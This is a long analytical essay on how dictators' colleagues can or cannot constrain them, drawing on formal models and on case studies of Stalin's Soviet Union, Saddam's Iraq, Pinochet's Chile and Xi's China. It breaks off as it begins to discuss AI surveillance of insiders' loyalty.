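A dictator's allies often cannot see how much money the state has. Boix and Svolik model this problem in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*. The ruler promises his allies a share of the state's revenue. In some years a crisis leaves no revenue to share, but only the ruler knows when this has happened. Allies who receive nothing can't tell whether the money ran out or the ruler kept it. They can punish him only by revolting, so they have to threaten a revolt whenever they go unpaid. Even an honest ruler may then be overthrown in a crisis, which gives him less reason to be honest.

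If a council reviews the accounts, the allies need to revolt only when the ruler cheats or shuts the council out. Let φ be the chance that a revolt succeeds, and δ the value the ruler places on next year's income relative to this year's. Without a council, he keeps his promise if

δ ≥ s / (s + φ(π − s))

and with a council, he keeps it if

δ ≥ s / (s + πφ(1 − s))

Suppose the allies' share is 40% and six years in ten are good.

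| Chance that a revolt succeeds | δ needed without a council | δ needed with a council |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A ruler with a δ of 0.88 keeps his promise with or without a council if a revolt has a 50% chance of success. If the chance is 20%, he keeps it only if there is a council. If the chance is 5%, he breaks it with or without one.

The chance of a successful revolt falls as the ruler's own power grows. Suppose he needs 60% of the power in the country to govern. If he holds 20% himself, he recruits allies with another 40%, and outsiders hold the rest. A challenger who wins over every outsider still needs half of the allies. If the ruler's own share rises to 30%, he needs allies with only another 30%, and the challenger must win over two-thirds of them. Once the ruler holds more than 40%, nobody can replace him, because everyone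 else combined has less than 60%.

The formal rules of the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, hardly changed after the purges of 1936–38, but Stalin now made the main decisions with a handful of colleagues, often late at night and without records. Between 1950 and 1952, when he was ill and often away from Moscow, the same colleagues met without him about 40 times a year and set up committees with clear procedures.

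The statistical evidence is less convincing. Boix and Svolik find that dictators with a legislature lasted 8.5 years on average, against 6.1 for those without, and that a legislature cut the risk of a coup to about an eighth. But they also find that leaders who take power by force tend to close legislatures, and those leaders may face more coups anyway. In October 2025, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* still described the evidence that legislatures stabilize dictatorships as limited.

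### Careers worth waiting for

A dictator has little reason to reward an ally who stays loyal and builds no following of his own, because that ally is harmless. Magaloni (2008) points out in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that the ally can foresee this and may do better by plotting. Paying him doesn't remove the danger, because an ally strong enough to seize power can take the money and revolt anyway.

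A party can help keep a dictator's allies loyal by promising them rewards later. Suppose a conspiracy is worth 3 to an ally, after allowing for its drawbacks and dangers. If the party offers him an even chance of a governorship worth 8, loyalty is worth 4 on average, so he waits. But he has to believe that the party will still exist when his turn comes, and that the dictator can't give the post to someone else. Magaloni therefore argues that a dictator must give the party real control over appointments. In Mexico, Plutarco Elías Calles, who founded the ruling party in 1929, also ruled out his own re-election, so rival generals could expect a turn.

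Magaloni thinks even unfair multiparty elections strengthen insiders, because a discontented faction can leave and run against the leader instead of plotting a coup. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former president's son, did this in Mexico in 1988, and many Mexicans believe only fraud kept him from winning.

Magaloni's figures for 1950 to 2000 show that about 95% of single-party regimes lasted more than ten years, compared with less than 10% of military regimes. These figures measure how long regimes last, not how far their leaders are restrained, and a party may also prolong a regime by helping its leader control everyone else. Magaloni counts a regime as single-party if one party holds every seat in the legislature, which would include Sékou Touré's Guinea. Meng (2019), in *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes*, found that most ruling parties between 1946 and 2008 did not survive their founding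 leader's death or departure.

Coup records also leave it unclear whether parties restrain their leaders. *Dictators beware!* describes a study by Sudduth and Nam Kyu Kim, which found that parties and legislatures reduce coups that replace only the leader but have almost no effect on coups that overthrow the whole regime. Regime-overthrowing coups made up more than 62% of coups between 1946 and 2010. Sudduth's explanation is that insiders can deal with a bad leader through the party, so they do not need a coup. But insiders too frightened to act would also stage few coups. Cases in which a party removed its leader, as the Soviet party removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, are better evidence of restraint.

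### Why would a leader accept a rival?

Meng argues in *Constraining Dictatorship* that a rule restrains a leader only if it gives someone else real power. A vice-president or defence minister who keeps the job for years can build a following. If the constitution also names the vice-president as successor, insiders who want to remove the leader already know whom to support. Tanzania and Guinea had similar ruling parties and elections, but Tanzania's constitution named a successor and the same people held key posts for long periods. Its founding president, Julius Nyerere, retired in 1985 and the party stayed in power. In Guinea, Sékou Touré left the posts of prime minister and defence minister empty for more than half his time in office, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average.

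A leader who creates such a post makes himself easier to overthrow. In *Accessing the State*, Meng uses a model to explain why he might still do it. The leader and the insiders divide the state's revenue in each of two periods, and the insiders can revolt in either one. If they are strong in the first period but may be weak in the second, they have reason to revolt in the first. Even all of that period's revenue may not be enough to buy them off, because they don't trust the leader to pay them in the second. He can prevent a revolt by giving them a post that will make them stronger in the second period.

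Suppose a revolt destroys 10% of the revenue, and the insiders' chance of winning one in the second period could be anything from 0 to 90%. The leader has to give up some power only if their chance of winning today is above 78%. If it is 85%, he must raise the lowest possible chance in the second period from 0 to about 28%. In this model, strong leaders never bind themselves, and even weak ones do so only partly.

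The model assumes that the leader cannot take back power he has given away, although insiders worry that he will. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* that a minister's salary, car and house are spoils rather than shared power if the ruler can take them away without consequences, and a weak party or court cannot impose any. Where these institutions are weak, insiders need their own armed force to defend their share, but they could also use it to overthrow the ruler.

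Meng tested her argument on 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 1960 and 2010. She found that leaders who began weak and accepted constraints faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in power longer than weak leaders who did not accept them. Wescott (2021), in a review of *Constraining Dictatorship*, writes that succession rules mattered much more than term limits, which do not name an heir. Leaders usually adopted succession rules in their first year and rarely revoked them.

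According to Wescott's summary, the book's strong leaders include independence heroes, rulers with oil money and officers who led coups. If coup leaders are strong, binding rules are least likely in the regimes that juntas create. But some coup leaders are very insecure. Mathieu Kérékou, for example, survived several coup attempts in his first two years as ruler of Benin.

Meng contrasts Cameroon with Côte d'Ivoire. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, a popular independence leader, left the vice-presidency of Côte d'Ivoire vacant and ruled for 33 years. Ahmadou Ahidjo of Cameroon was unpopular and widely seen as a French collaborator, so he gave out cabinet posts to win support. In 1975 he made Paul Biya prime minister and legal successor, and in 1982 he resigned in Biya's favour. Ahidjo then tried to keep control as head of the party, but Biya drove him into exile, which shows that a post can turn an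 appointee into a rival. The succession rule made the transfer of power peaceful, but nobody then managed to restrain Biya, who had parliament abolish presidential term limits in 2008 and was still president more than forty years after taking over.

### Whoever fills the posts

On paper, many ruling parties choose their leaders from the bottom up. Local branches send delegates to a congress, the congress elects a central committee, and the committee elects the leader. But if the leader appoints the local party secretaries, they can choose delegates who will support him, even though members still vote at every stage. Stalin built his majority in much this way as general secretary.

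A leader can win control of a committee without expelling anyone. For example, a leader might start with six loyal members on a committee of 25, where removing him takes 13 votes. If four of the other members die or retire each year and he replaces them with loyalists, he has 14 loyal members after two years. The remaining 11 are too few to remove him.

Colleagues can most easily stop a leader from filling party seats with loyalists at the start, when the appointments still look routine. After two years, they need the votes of people who owe their seats to the leader. Magaloni similarly expects legislatures and courts to serve the interests of whoever appoints their members. A party is more likely to restrain its leader if several people share control of appointments, or if some members have a base of support independent of the leader, such as a region or a trade union.

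Biya shows that appointees do not always stay loyal. They obey partly because the leader can dismiss them, and an appointee who has held a powerful post for years may be hard to dismiss. This is probably why Mobutu and other personalist rulers moved their ministers so often.

### Parties that leaders create

First leaders who inherited a party older than the regime gained personal power more slowly, perhaps because such a party may have members and local leaders who do not owe their positions to the dictator. In *Dictatorial Survival Strategies in Challenging Conditions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) argue that a dictator who founds a party after the seizure usually does so to protect himself from the soldiers who put him in power.

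If the army is divided, sharing power with fellow officers does little to protect a dictator. Kérékou's predecessors in Benin consulted officers from many factions and still lost power in coups. In 1974 Kérékou began to build a party and filled its politburo with six close friends. With civilian support, he removed the most dangerous officers from their commands, and he kept control until 1990.

Unarmed civilians cannot easily overthrow a dictator, but they can make a coup harder, because most plotters want to avoid a fight and an order to fire on a crowd may split their own troops. When two leading officers in Paraguay publicly criticized a treaty that Alfredo Stroessner had signed, he had the Colorado Party organize letters to the newspapers and a demonstration in the capital. The party was decades older than his regime, but he had purged it and made it obedient, so a party's age does not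 guarantee its independence.

Geddes and colleagues find that dictators are more likely to found a party if the armed group that seized power was divided. Those who do so face fewer coups, and both they and their regimes last longer. This may be partly because a leader has to survive for a while before he can build a party. A party also does not always save its founder. Ziaur Rahman of Bangladesh created one in 1978 because he could not rely on the army, and officers killed him in 1981.

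Democratic Audit's *What happens when a strongman dictator creates his own political party?* (2017) describes the same motive in personalist regimes and contrasts them with Uganda under Idi Amin, who had no party and relied on purging the army. A new party can therefore help a leader escape the control of the officers who seized power with him, especially if he chooses its executive committee himself.

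### China's succession rules

China's Communist Party fought its way to power and is much older than its current leader, Xi Jinping, so it should be one of the parties best able to restrain a leader. After Mao Zedong's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping and other senior figures tried to prevent another ruler from holding power for life. The constitution of 1982 limited the state president to two consecutive five-year terms. The much more powerful posts of party general secretary and chairman of the party's Central Military Commission had no such limit. From 2002, an informal rule also required leaders aged 68 or over to retire at the party congress held every five years.

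Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002 but kept the military chairmanship until 2004. Hu Jintao handed both posts to Xi in 2012 and the presidency a few months later. In March 2018 the national legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions. Xi took a third term as party leader in October 2022, aged 69, while the premier, Li Keqiang, left the leadership at 67. Xi began a third term as president in March 2023.

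One reading is that the rules never bound anyone powerful, and lasted only until a leader strong enough to ignore them wanted to stay. Deng was never general secretary or president, but he removed two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. In 1997 the party used an age limit of 70 to retire a rival of Jiang, while Jiang himself stayed at 71. Hu Jintao was the only leader to give up all his posts on time.

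On the other reading, the rules did restrain leaders until Xi broke them. Jiang wanted to keep his influence, but he still gave up the party leadership and, two years later, command of the armed forces. Ambitious officials could expect the top posts to fall vacant, which gave them a reason to wait, as in Magaloni's theory. Tung and Wu use theories of power-sharing to explain the regime's stability and economic growth before Xi, and take that period as the baseline for judging his rule. Xi also spent five years removing rivals before he changed the constitution, and he might not have needed to remove them if nobody had cared about the rule he was changing.

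The second reading seems more accurate for roughly 2002 to 2012, but the written rules were probably not the main restraint. Deng had picked Hu as a future leader in 1992, ten years before Jiang stepped down, so Jiang did not choose his own heir. Hu is widely thought to have preferred Li Keqiang to Xi, who had the support of Jiang and other senior figures. Hu and Xi both became vice-chairmen of the military commission before they took over. Each outgoing leader therefore faced a named successor with powerful backers, which fits Meng's theory.

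Xi has not allowed anyone to reach that position. In 2017 the party expelled Sun Zhengcai, a Politburo member whom many had seen as a possible successor, and a court later jailed him for life for bribery. Hu Chunhua, another possible successor, did not join the Politburo's Standing Committee that year and lost his Politburo seat in 2022. Xi also changed how the party chose its leaders. Before the congresses of 2007 and 2012, the party had polled several hundred senior officials on who should join the Politburo. In 2017 it replaced the poll with private interviews, many of which Xi conducted himself. By 2022 his allies filled the Standing Committee.

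*Constraining Dictatorship* came out in 2020, two years after the term limit ended, but Meng still describes China as having established norms that govern promotion and a constitution that stands above both leader and party. That describes the formal rules better than the balance of power behind them. Boix and Svolik's model would predict the end of the term limit if Xi's appointments and purges had already made a revolt by his colleagues hopeless, though nobody outside the leadership can measure whether they had.

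Hu and Xi were both prepared for the succession while serving on the military commission. After the purge of the generals, Xi was still its only civilian member, so nobody was being prepared there to succeed him. The next party congress is due in 2027, when Xi will be 74.

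## How did power narrow in the Soviet Union, Iraq and Chile?

Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Augusto Pinochet each started as one member of a ruling group. Stalin and Saddam eventually could have almost any colleague shot. Pinochet governed Chile for more than sixteen years, but when he lost a plebiscite in 1988, the heads of the navy, air force and police refused to help him stay, and he had to accept the result. All three men used appointments and a secret police against their colleagues, but Pinochet's colleagues could still call on more force than Stalin's or Saddam's could.

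### The Soviet Union: one set of allies after another

In April 1922 the leaders of the Soviet Communist Party made Stalin its general secretary. Lenin still dominated the Politburo, which decided policy, but the new job put Stalin in charge of the Secretariat and the Orgburo, which assigned officials to posts across the country. *The Nature of Stalin's Dictatorship* (Rees, 2004) describes how control of these two bodies helped him shape the delegations to party congresses, and through them the Central Committee, which formally elected the Politburo.

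Lenin saw the danger when he was already too ill to act on it. In his last writings he proposed making the Politburo answer to a larger assembly that would include the Central Control Commission, the party's disciplinary inspectorate. In a postscript to his political testament, he urged his colleagues to remove Stalin as general secretary. Lenin had wanted the commission to check Stalin, and the party enlarged it, but a succession of Stalin's allies ran it. In 1928 Stalin gave its leading members votes in the Politburo and used them to outmanoeuvre his opponents there.

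Stalin's colleagues had perhaps their best chance to remove him in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death, when the Central Committee heard the postscript to Lenin's testament. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev argued for keeping Stalin because they were more afraid of Leon Trotsky, who headed the Red Army. According to Stalin's secretary, Boris Bazhanov, Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev settled the Politburo's main business in Stalin's office before each meeting. Trotsky complained that they shut him out. He lost control of the army in January 1925 without ever trying to use it against them.

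Zinoviev and Kamenev turned on Stalin later that year. At the party congress in December, the delegates backed the leadership by 559 votes to 65, and most of the 65 came from Zinoviev's base in Leningrad. Trotsky joined Zinoviev and Kamenev in 1926, but Stalin defeated all three with the support of Nikolai Bukharin, the party's leading theorist, Alexei Rykov, the head of government, and Mikhail Tomsky, the head of the trade unions. In 1928 and 1929 he turned on these allies, and by the end of 1930 none of them had a seat on the Politburo.

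Each set of allies acted like the short-sighted officers in the coalition model, who expel a rival for the immediate gain and ignore what happens next. Bukharin saw the danger in 1928, when he described Stalin to Kamenev as a Genghis Khan who would kill them all, but by then Kamenev no longer had the power to help him.

Rees points out that Stalin's victories came from building coalitions around policy as well as from controlling appointments. His turn to rapid industrialization in 1928 won over economic planners, the managers of heavy industry and some army commanders, who wanted modern weapons. Officials could support Stalin because they owed him their jobs, because they agreed with him, or both.

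### The Politburo stops meeting

The men who filled the Politburo after 1929 had risen with Stalin's help and did not speak to him as equals the way Trotsky or Bukharin had. But they kept meeting and making decisions together for a few more years. Minutes and agendas that historians have read since 1991 show when this changed.

| Year | Full sessions | Working sessions | Share of decisions approved at full sessions |
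|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 75 | 0 | 61% |
| 1929 | 51 | 54 | 47% |
| 1932 | 30 | 17 | 39% |
| 1933 | 24 | 0 | 13% |
| 1936 | 9 | 0 | 3% |
| 1938 | 4 | 0 | 1% |

Full sessions became less frequent after 1927, but smaller working sessions made up for this at first. By 1933 the working sessions had ended, and that year the total number of meetings fell by half. Famine was spreading, which gave the leaders a practical reason to want quicker decisions. They now approved most proposals by polling members one at a time. In 1936 they approved more than 3,200 decisions this way, many of them trivial.

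A member who disliked a proposal could still object, but he could no longer see his colleagues' reactions or learn in a meeting that others shared his doubts. The real discussions moved to Stalin's office in the Kremlin, where he chose the topics and who attended. Stalin's allies lost the shared information that, in Boix and Svolik's theory, makes regular councils valuable.

Stalin also gained access to information that his colleagues lacked. In the mid-1920s, all Politburo members and some Central Committee members received the secret police's reports on conditions in the country. By 1932, some of the most sensitive reports on the countryside seem to have gone only to Stalin, his deputy Vyacheslav Molotov and the minister of agriculture. Other colleagues who doubted a story about saboteurs had no evidence of their own to challenge it.

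Two of Stalin's colleagues tried to resist him in 1933. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, and Lazar Kaganovich, who managed the party apparatus, backed a Politburo resolution rebuking the state prosecutor, who was pursuing industrial officials over incomplete combine harvesters. Stalin wrote Kaganovich an angry letter and had the resolution withdrawn. The two men went on protecting their officials for a while, but neither challenged Stalin's right to overrule them.

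Historians disagree about when this became one-person rule. Rees argues that the basis of a personal dictatorship was in place by 1933, because no institution could hold Stalin to account after that. Khlevniuk (2008), in *Master of the House*, draws on the same archives but argues that remnants of collective leadership survived until the terror of 1937–38 destroyed them. Stephen Wheatcroft, who wrote a chapter in the volume Rees edited, thinks that almost until his death Stalin worked as the head of a team whose members he chose.

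A leader may ignore a committee and still be unable to do without its members, so counting meetings can't settle the date. In 1932 Stalin wanted to remove Stanislav Kosior and Vlas Chubar, who ran Ukraine, but failed. Rees suggests that Stalin lacked replacements and that the two may have had support among other leaders. Within seven years Stalin had both shot. That change is good evidence for Khlevniuk's later date, at least for when the process ended.

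### The terror

In December 1934 a gunman killed Sergei Kirov, the party chief in Leningrad. Rees judges that Stalin probably exploited the murder rather than arranged it. Stalin drafted new laws against dissidents, and in August 1936 a court condemned Zinoviev and Kamenev to death after a staged trial. A month later Stalin replaced Genrikh Yagoda, the head of the secret police, complaining that it was four years behind in rooting out enemies.

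Yagoda's successor, Nikolai Yezhov, used the police against the people who might have stopped Stalin. In June 1937 a military court sentenced Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders to death. Nikita Khrushchev later reported that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. Most of the victims had no political influence. The police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, including peasants, priests and members of national minorities.

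Nobody attempted a coup against Stalin, and historians have found no good evidence that Tukhachevsky was planning one. The police chiefs, Yagoda and Yezhov, did not become rivals either, though they had more armed men near the Kremlin than anyone else. Stalin had Yagoda shot in 1938, replaced Yezhov that November, and had Yezhov shot in 1940. Both men had organized the arrests of people who might otherwise have defended them.

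### Counting the dead in the Politburo

Acemoglu and colleagues use the Politburo as their main historical example of a shrinking coalition. They count 40 members appointed between 1919 and 1952, of whom 12 survived through 1952. The 28 deaths included 17 executions, two suicides, one death in prison soon after arrest and one assassination. Grigory Petrovsky was the only member who left the Politburo in that period and survived.

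Rees counts 36 Politburo members and candidates between June 1924 and October 1952, excluding Stalin. Fourteen were executed, two killed themselves, Soviet agents assassinated Trotsky, and two died in suspicious circumstances. Five died naturally, and the other 12 outlived Stalin. The totals differ partly because Rees starts later and so omits, for example, Nikolai Krestinsky, who left the Politburo in 1921 and was executed in 1938.

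To explain the killings, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine five members with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, where Stalin has 20. The total is 42, so a plot needs more than 21. Stalin is just too weak to act alone. He could win with any one partner, but each refuses because he would then be helpless against Stalin. The other four have 22 between them and could remove Stalin, but the man with 10 refuses because the three weakest, with 12 between them, would then expel him. All five therefore stay.

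| Who disappears | Power left | More than half | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42 | Above 21 | All five stay |
| The member with 5 | 37 | Above 18.5 | Stalin rules alone |
| The member with 10 | 32 | Above 16 | Stalin rules alone |
| Stalin | 22 | Above 11 | 3, 4 and 5 expel 10 |

They apply this to the suicides of Tomsky and Ordzhonikidze, which they argue upset the balance and made the later executions possible. They interpret Andrei Zhdanov's death in 1948 similarly, because it exposed his followers to a new purge after nine years without the execution of a member. After Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrenty Beria, who controlled the police, was the strongest man left. His colleagues arrested him in June and had him shot in December, as the model predicts for the member with 10.

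The account of Beria's fall is persuasive, though his colleagues also needed army officers to arrest him. Historians would object more to the account of the 1930s, because the suicides of Tomsky and Ordzhonikidze look more like results of the terror than causes of it. Tomsky had lost his Politburo seat in 1930, and he killed himself in August 1936 because he expected to be arrested. Ordzhonikidze died in February 1937 after a row with Stalin, a few weeks after the execution of his deputy, Georgy Pyatakov.

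The choice of victims also fits the model poorly. Seven of the fourteen executed men on Rees's list had left the Politburo by the end of 1930. Expelled members have no power in the model, so a ruler has no reason to kill them years later. Of the twelve full and candidate members who served with Stalin in February 1932, he had only two shot, and six outlived him. In the model, a ruler strong enough to expel everyone does so to keep all the spoils. Stalin needed people to run the railways, the army and the party, and he kept several of the same men in office for another fifteen years.

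The result also depends on the numbers chosen. If Stalin's power were 23 instead of 20, he could have expelled the other four at the start. The example therefore shows that a death could destabilize a balanced group, but not that the Politburo was balanced in 1936. Rees writes that historians who have looked for a Politburo able to constrain Stalin have largely failed to find one.

### Iraq: the deputy who ran the police

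The Baath, an Arab nationalist party, seized power in Iraq in February 1963 with the help of allied officers, who forced it out nine months later. When its leaders planned another coup in 1968, they again needed officers from outside the party, but this time the leaders moved against those officers before the officers could turn on them.

On 17 July 1968 Abd al-Razzaq al-Nayif, of military intelligence, and Ibrahim al-Daud, who commanded the Republican Guard, helped the Baathists take the presidential palace. Nayif became prime minister and Daud defence minister. On 30 July, while Daud was visiting Iraqi troops in Jordan, Saddam and a group of armed men seized Nayif at the palace and put him on a plane out of the country. The Baath's senior officer, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, was now president, prime minister and commander-in-chief.

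A Revolutionary Command Council of five officers governed Iraq. Saddam was 31, had never served in the army and was not yet on the council. He ran the party's own security organization, and al-Bakr, a relative from the same district, relied on him as a counterweight to two powerful officers on the council, defence minister Hardan al-Tikriti and interior minister Salih Mahdi Ammash.

In November 1969 al-Bakr enlarged the council with civilians from the party, and Saddam became its vice-chairman. In April 1970 the two officers, Hardan and Ammash, became vice-presidents of Iraq, a nominal promotion that took away their ministries and their daily contact with the troops and police. Al-Bakr dismissed Hardan that October, and gunmen killed him in Kuwait in March 1971. Ammash became ambassador to Moscow later that year. Neither could organize resistance after losing his command, and each had reason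 to see the other as a competitor.

The weakness in Saddam's method was the security chief himself. Nadhim Kazzar, a brutal party man, headed the General Security Directorate. On 30 June 1973 he took the defence and interior ministers hostage and planned to have al-Bakr killed at Baghdad airport when the president returned from a trip abroad. Al-Bakr's plane was late, and Kazzar lost his nerve and fled towards Iran with his hostages. His men shot the defence minister dead before troops caught Kazzar. A special court set up within days had him and a large group of alleged accomplices executed.

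Iraq's score on the personalism index rose by half after this plot. The index scores the regime's formal leader, who in 1973 was al-Bakr, and he did take over the defence ministry. But much of the practical gain in power went to his deputy, Saddam. Saddam had the party's security organization rebuilt as a general intelligence service, and he placed relatives and close associates in the security agencies, which also watched one another. He also used the trial to remove a civilian rival, the respected party theorist Abd al-Khaliq al-Samarrai. The court sentenced al-Samarrai to death, but the leadership commuted the sentence to life in prison.

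President al-Bakr was in poor health, and he handed more and more of the government's work to his deputy, Saddam. Rising oil income after 1973 paid for new jobs, housing and a larger party militia. In 1977 Adnan Khairallah, Saddam's cousin and brother-in-law and al-Bakr's son-in-law, became defence minister. If al-Bakr had wanted to dismiss Saddam by then, he would have had to give the order mostly to Saddam's own men.

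On 16 July 1979 al-Bakr resigned, officially because of his health. Many accounts say that Saddam pushed him out, partly to stop a planned union with Syria in which President Hafez al-Assad would have outranked him. The secretary of the council, Muhyi Abdul-Hussein Mashhadi, reportedly asked for a vote on the resignation. Six days later Saddam called several hundred senior party members to a filmed meeting in a Baghdad hall. Mashhadi, who had already been arrested, confessed on stage to a Syrian plot. An official read out the names of other supposed plotters, and guards led them from the room one at a time.

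A party court sentenced 22 people to death, including five members of the council, and Saddam had other party leaders join the firing squads. Taking part made it hard for them to claim later that they had opposed the purge. The regime also executed Samarrai, who had been in prison since 1973. He could not have played much part in any plot, but an imprisoned rival can still serve others as a replacement leader.

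Saddam's purge, in the first week of his presidency, is better evidence of what he already controlled than of a sudden opportunity. He had spent a decade putting his own people into the services that would have had to stop him. The timing fits Sudduth's theory, which predicts that a new leader will be bold at that point, but Saddam had not just won a coup.

Two studies of the regime's internal records help explain how it held together afterwards. Joseph Sassoon's *Saddam Hussein's Ba'th Party* (2012) shows that party officials kept files on the political reliability of ordinary Iraqis and their relatives, and handed out medals, money and university places as well as punishments. In *State of Repression* (2018), the political scientist Lisa Blaydes argues that the government knew much less about some communities than others, and punished people collectively where it couldn't identify individual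 opponents. But most of the surviving files date from after 1979. For the conspiracies of the 1970s, historians still depend heavily on memoirs, exiles and the regime's own announcements, and it remains uncertain whether the alleged Syrian plot was real.

### Chile: a president with three colleagues he could not command

Chile's coup of 11 September 1973 brought four commanders to power. Pinochet led the army, José Toribio Merino the navy, Gustavo Leigh the air force and César Mendoza the national police. Merino and Leigh had pressed for the coup, and Pinochet had joined them only two days before it. The junta made him its chairman, and he said at first that the post would rotate.

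In Chile, a decree that served as the junta's statute gave Pinochet executive power in June 1974, and that December he took the title of president of the republic. He appointed the ministers and controlled careers in the army, the largest service. The junta also created a secret police, the DINA, in June 1974. On paper it answered to the whole junta, but in practice its head, Manuel Contreras, reported to Pinochet. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile* describes the years before the 1980 constitution as the period of major change to the country's institutions, and most of Pinochet's gains date from then.

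Leigh objected to nearly all of this. He disliked the free-market economic policy and the growth of Pinochet's personal power, and in January 1978 he opposed a hastily arranged referendum on support for the president. In July he told an Italian newspaper that Chile needed a timetable for returning to civilian rule. On 24 July the other three members of the junta declared him unable to continue in office, while soldiers surrounded air force bases. Most of the air force's generals left with him. Fernando Matthei, a more junior general, took over command of the air force and Leigh's seat on the junta.

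Up to this point, Chile's story resembles Iraq's. Many scholars have concluded that Pinochet ruled alone from then on, if not earlier. Among political scientists, Karen Remmer called his government a case of personal rule, and Arturo Valenzuela described its early years as the consolidation of one-man rule. *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002) reports that the opposition at the time took a similar view of the 1980 constitution, seeing it as a façade behind which military rule carried on as before.

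Robert Barros wrote that book to argue the opposite. He accepts that Pinochet dominated the government, but he calls Chile a dictatorship bound by a constitution of its own making. He argues that this was possible because several commanders shared power. The 1974 statute separated the presidency from lawmaking, which stayed with the junta. The junta could pass a law or amend the constitution only if all its members agreed, so each commander had a veto. Each also ran his own service, with its own promotions, budget and weapons.

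On this reading, Leigh's removal shows the limits of Pinochet's power as well as its extent. Pinochet needed Merino and Mendoza to dismiss Leigh, and he did not gain control of the air force, whose seat and veto passed to Matthei, another air force officer. When Mendoza resigned in 1985 over a murder case involving his men, another police officer replaced him. In the coalition model, the winners divide an expelled member's power among themselves, but in Chile that member's institution kept it.

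Voters ratified the constitution on 11 September 1980 in a plebiscite held without an electoral register, and *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* notes that it took effect six months later. It gave Pinochet another eight years as president. In 1988 the commanders would propose a candidate for the next term, and voters would accept or reject him. The constitution also set up a tribunal to review laws. In 1985 the tribunal ruled that a proper electoral court had to supervise the 1988 plebiscite. The government had not intended such supervision, which made the result much harder to falsify.

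The commanders did not use their veto in August 1988, when it might have mattered most. They nominated Pinochet, although several of them would have preferred a civilian, who might have had a better chance of winning. This is probably the best evidence for the view that he had become too strong for his colleagues to refuse.

Five weeks later, on 5 October, about 56% of voters rejected another term for Pinochet. The government delayed announcing the results that night, and Matthei told reporters as he arrived at the presidential palace that the opposition seemed to have won. Inside, by Matthei's account, Pinochet asked the commanders to sign a decree giving him emergency powers, and they refused. Declassified US intelligence reports also describe Pinochet as ready to override the vote. Without the other services, he would have had to send the army into the streets to overturn a result that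 a colleague had just publicly conceded. He accepted defeat, and an elected president took office in March 1990.

Pinochet faced other obstacles besides the commanders. The opposition had its own count of the votes, the US government had warned against fraud, and a leading conservative politician accepted the result on television that night. A sceptic could also argue that Pinochet gave way because Matthei commanded aircraft and Merino commanded ships, and that the law mattered little.

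That objection is less damaging to Barros than it looks, because he never claims that the text alone restrained Pinochet. The rules set out what the commanders were entitled to refuse, and because they had their own forces, Pinochet had to take a refusal seriously. On the laws, the other services and the succession, Barros's argument fits the evidence better than the idea that Pinochet ruled alone. But nobody did much to restrain Pinochet within the army or in the daily work of government, including most of the repression. Geddes therefore seems right to place Chile in a mixed category.

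### The same points compared

| | Soviet Union | Iraq | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held arms | An army under Stalin's ally from late 1925, and a police force that came to answer to him | Officers at first, then Saddam's relatives and rival security services | Four services, each under its own commander |
| Who filled posts | Stalin's Secretariat | Al-Bakr, and increasingly Saddam | Pinochet in the government and army, the other commanders in their own services |
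| Main rules | Party elections and a ban on factions | A provisional constitution that the council could rewrite | Unanimity for laws, and the constitution of 1980 |
| Time taken | 7 years to defeat his rivals, 16 to the end of the terror | 11 years | Incomplete after more than 16 years |
| A missed chance to stop it | The vote of May 1924 | The years before the officers lost their ministries in 1970 | The removal of Leigh in 1978 |

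In the Soviet Union and Iraq, the eventual ruler began in a post that looked secondary. Stalin had an administrative job under Lenin, and Saddam was a civilian deputy in a regime of officers. Their colleagues worried more about obvious threats, such as a famous army leader or an ambitious defence minister, and accepted help against them from Stalin and Saddam, who kept the files. Al-Bakr could probably have dismissed Saddam in 1970, but he would then have faced Hardan and Ammash without Saddam's help.

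All three countries had written rules, and in the Soviet Union one of them helped power narrow. The party had banned factions in 1921, so members who organized against the general secretary were breaking party discipline, while his own organizing was part of his job. In Iraq, the council could change the constitution whenever its leading members agreed, and nobody outside the leadership had the means to object. Chile's unanimity rule was different because each person who benefited from it commanded troops, ships, aircraft or police.

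Three cases cannot prove that separate forces were the cause. Chile also had a long tradition of legal government, a professional officer corps, and no ruling party through which Pinochet could fill posts across society. Argentina gives the argument some support. Its army, navy and air force shared power from 1976 and changed presidents several times before the regime collapsed in 1983, and no president became a personal ruler. Iraq shows that having several armed organizations is not enough to prevent personal rule. Saddam had many, but he appointed their leaders, who had no seat or veto that would pass to a successor from their own ranks.

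The consequences of helping to remove a colleague also depended on whether the helper commanded forces of his own. Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin isolate Trotsky, and al-Bakr used Saddam to break the officers' power. When Stalin and Saddam later turned on them, none of the three had forces to fall back on. Merino and Mendoza helped Pinochet remove Leigh in 1978, but Merino still commanded the navy ten years later, when Pinochet needed his signature.

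## Can AI surveillance tell a ruler which insiders are disloyal?

Al-Bakr survived his own security chief's plot in 1973 largely because his plane was late. A ruler can seldom tell a loyal officer from one who is waiting for a chance to overthrow him, because both praise him and carry out his orders. The economist Timur Kuran calls this kind of pretence "preference falsification". The ruler must therefore either leave his officers alone and risk a coup, or remove people on weak suspicion.

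Hidden loyalties hinder plotters too. An officer who wants the ruler gone doesn't know which colleagues agree with him, so he has to sound them out. Those conversations are among the riskiest parts of a plot, and a surveillance system would have to detect them or the traces they leave.

### What monitoring could add

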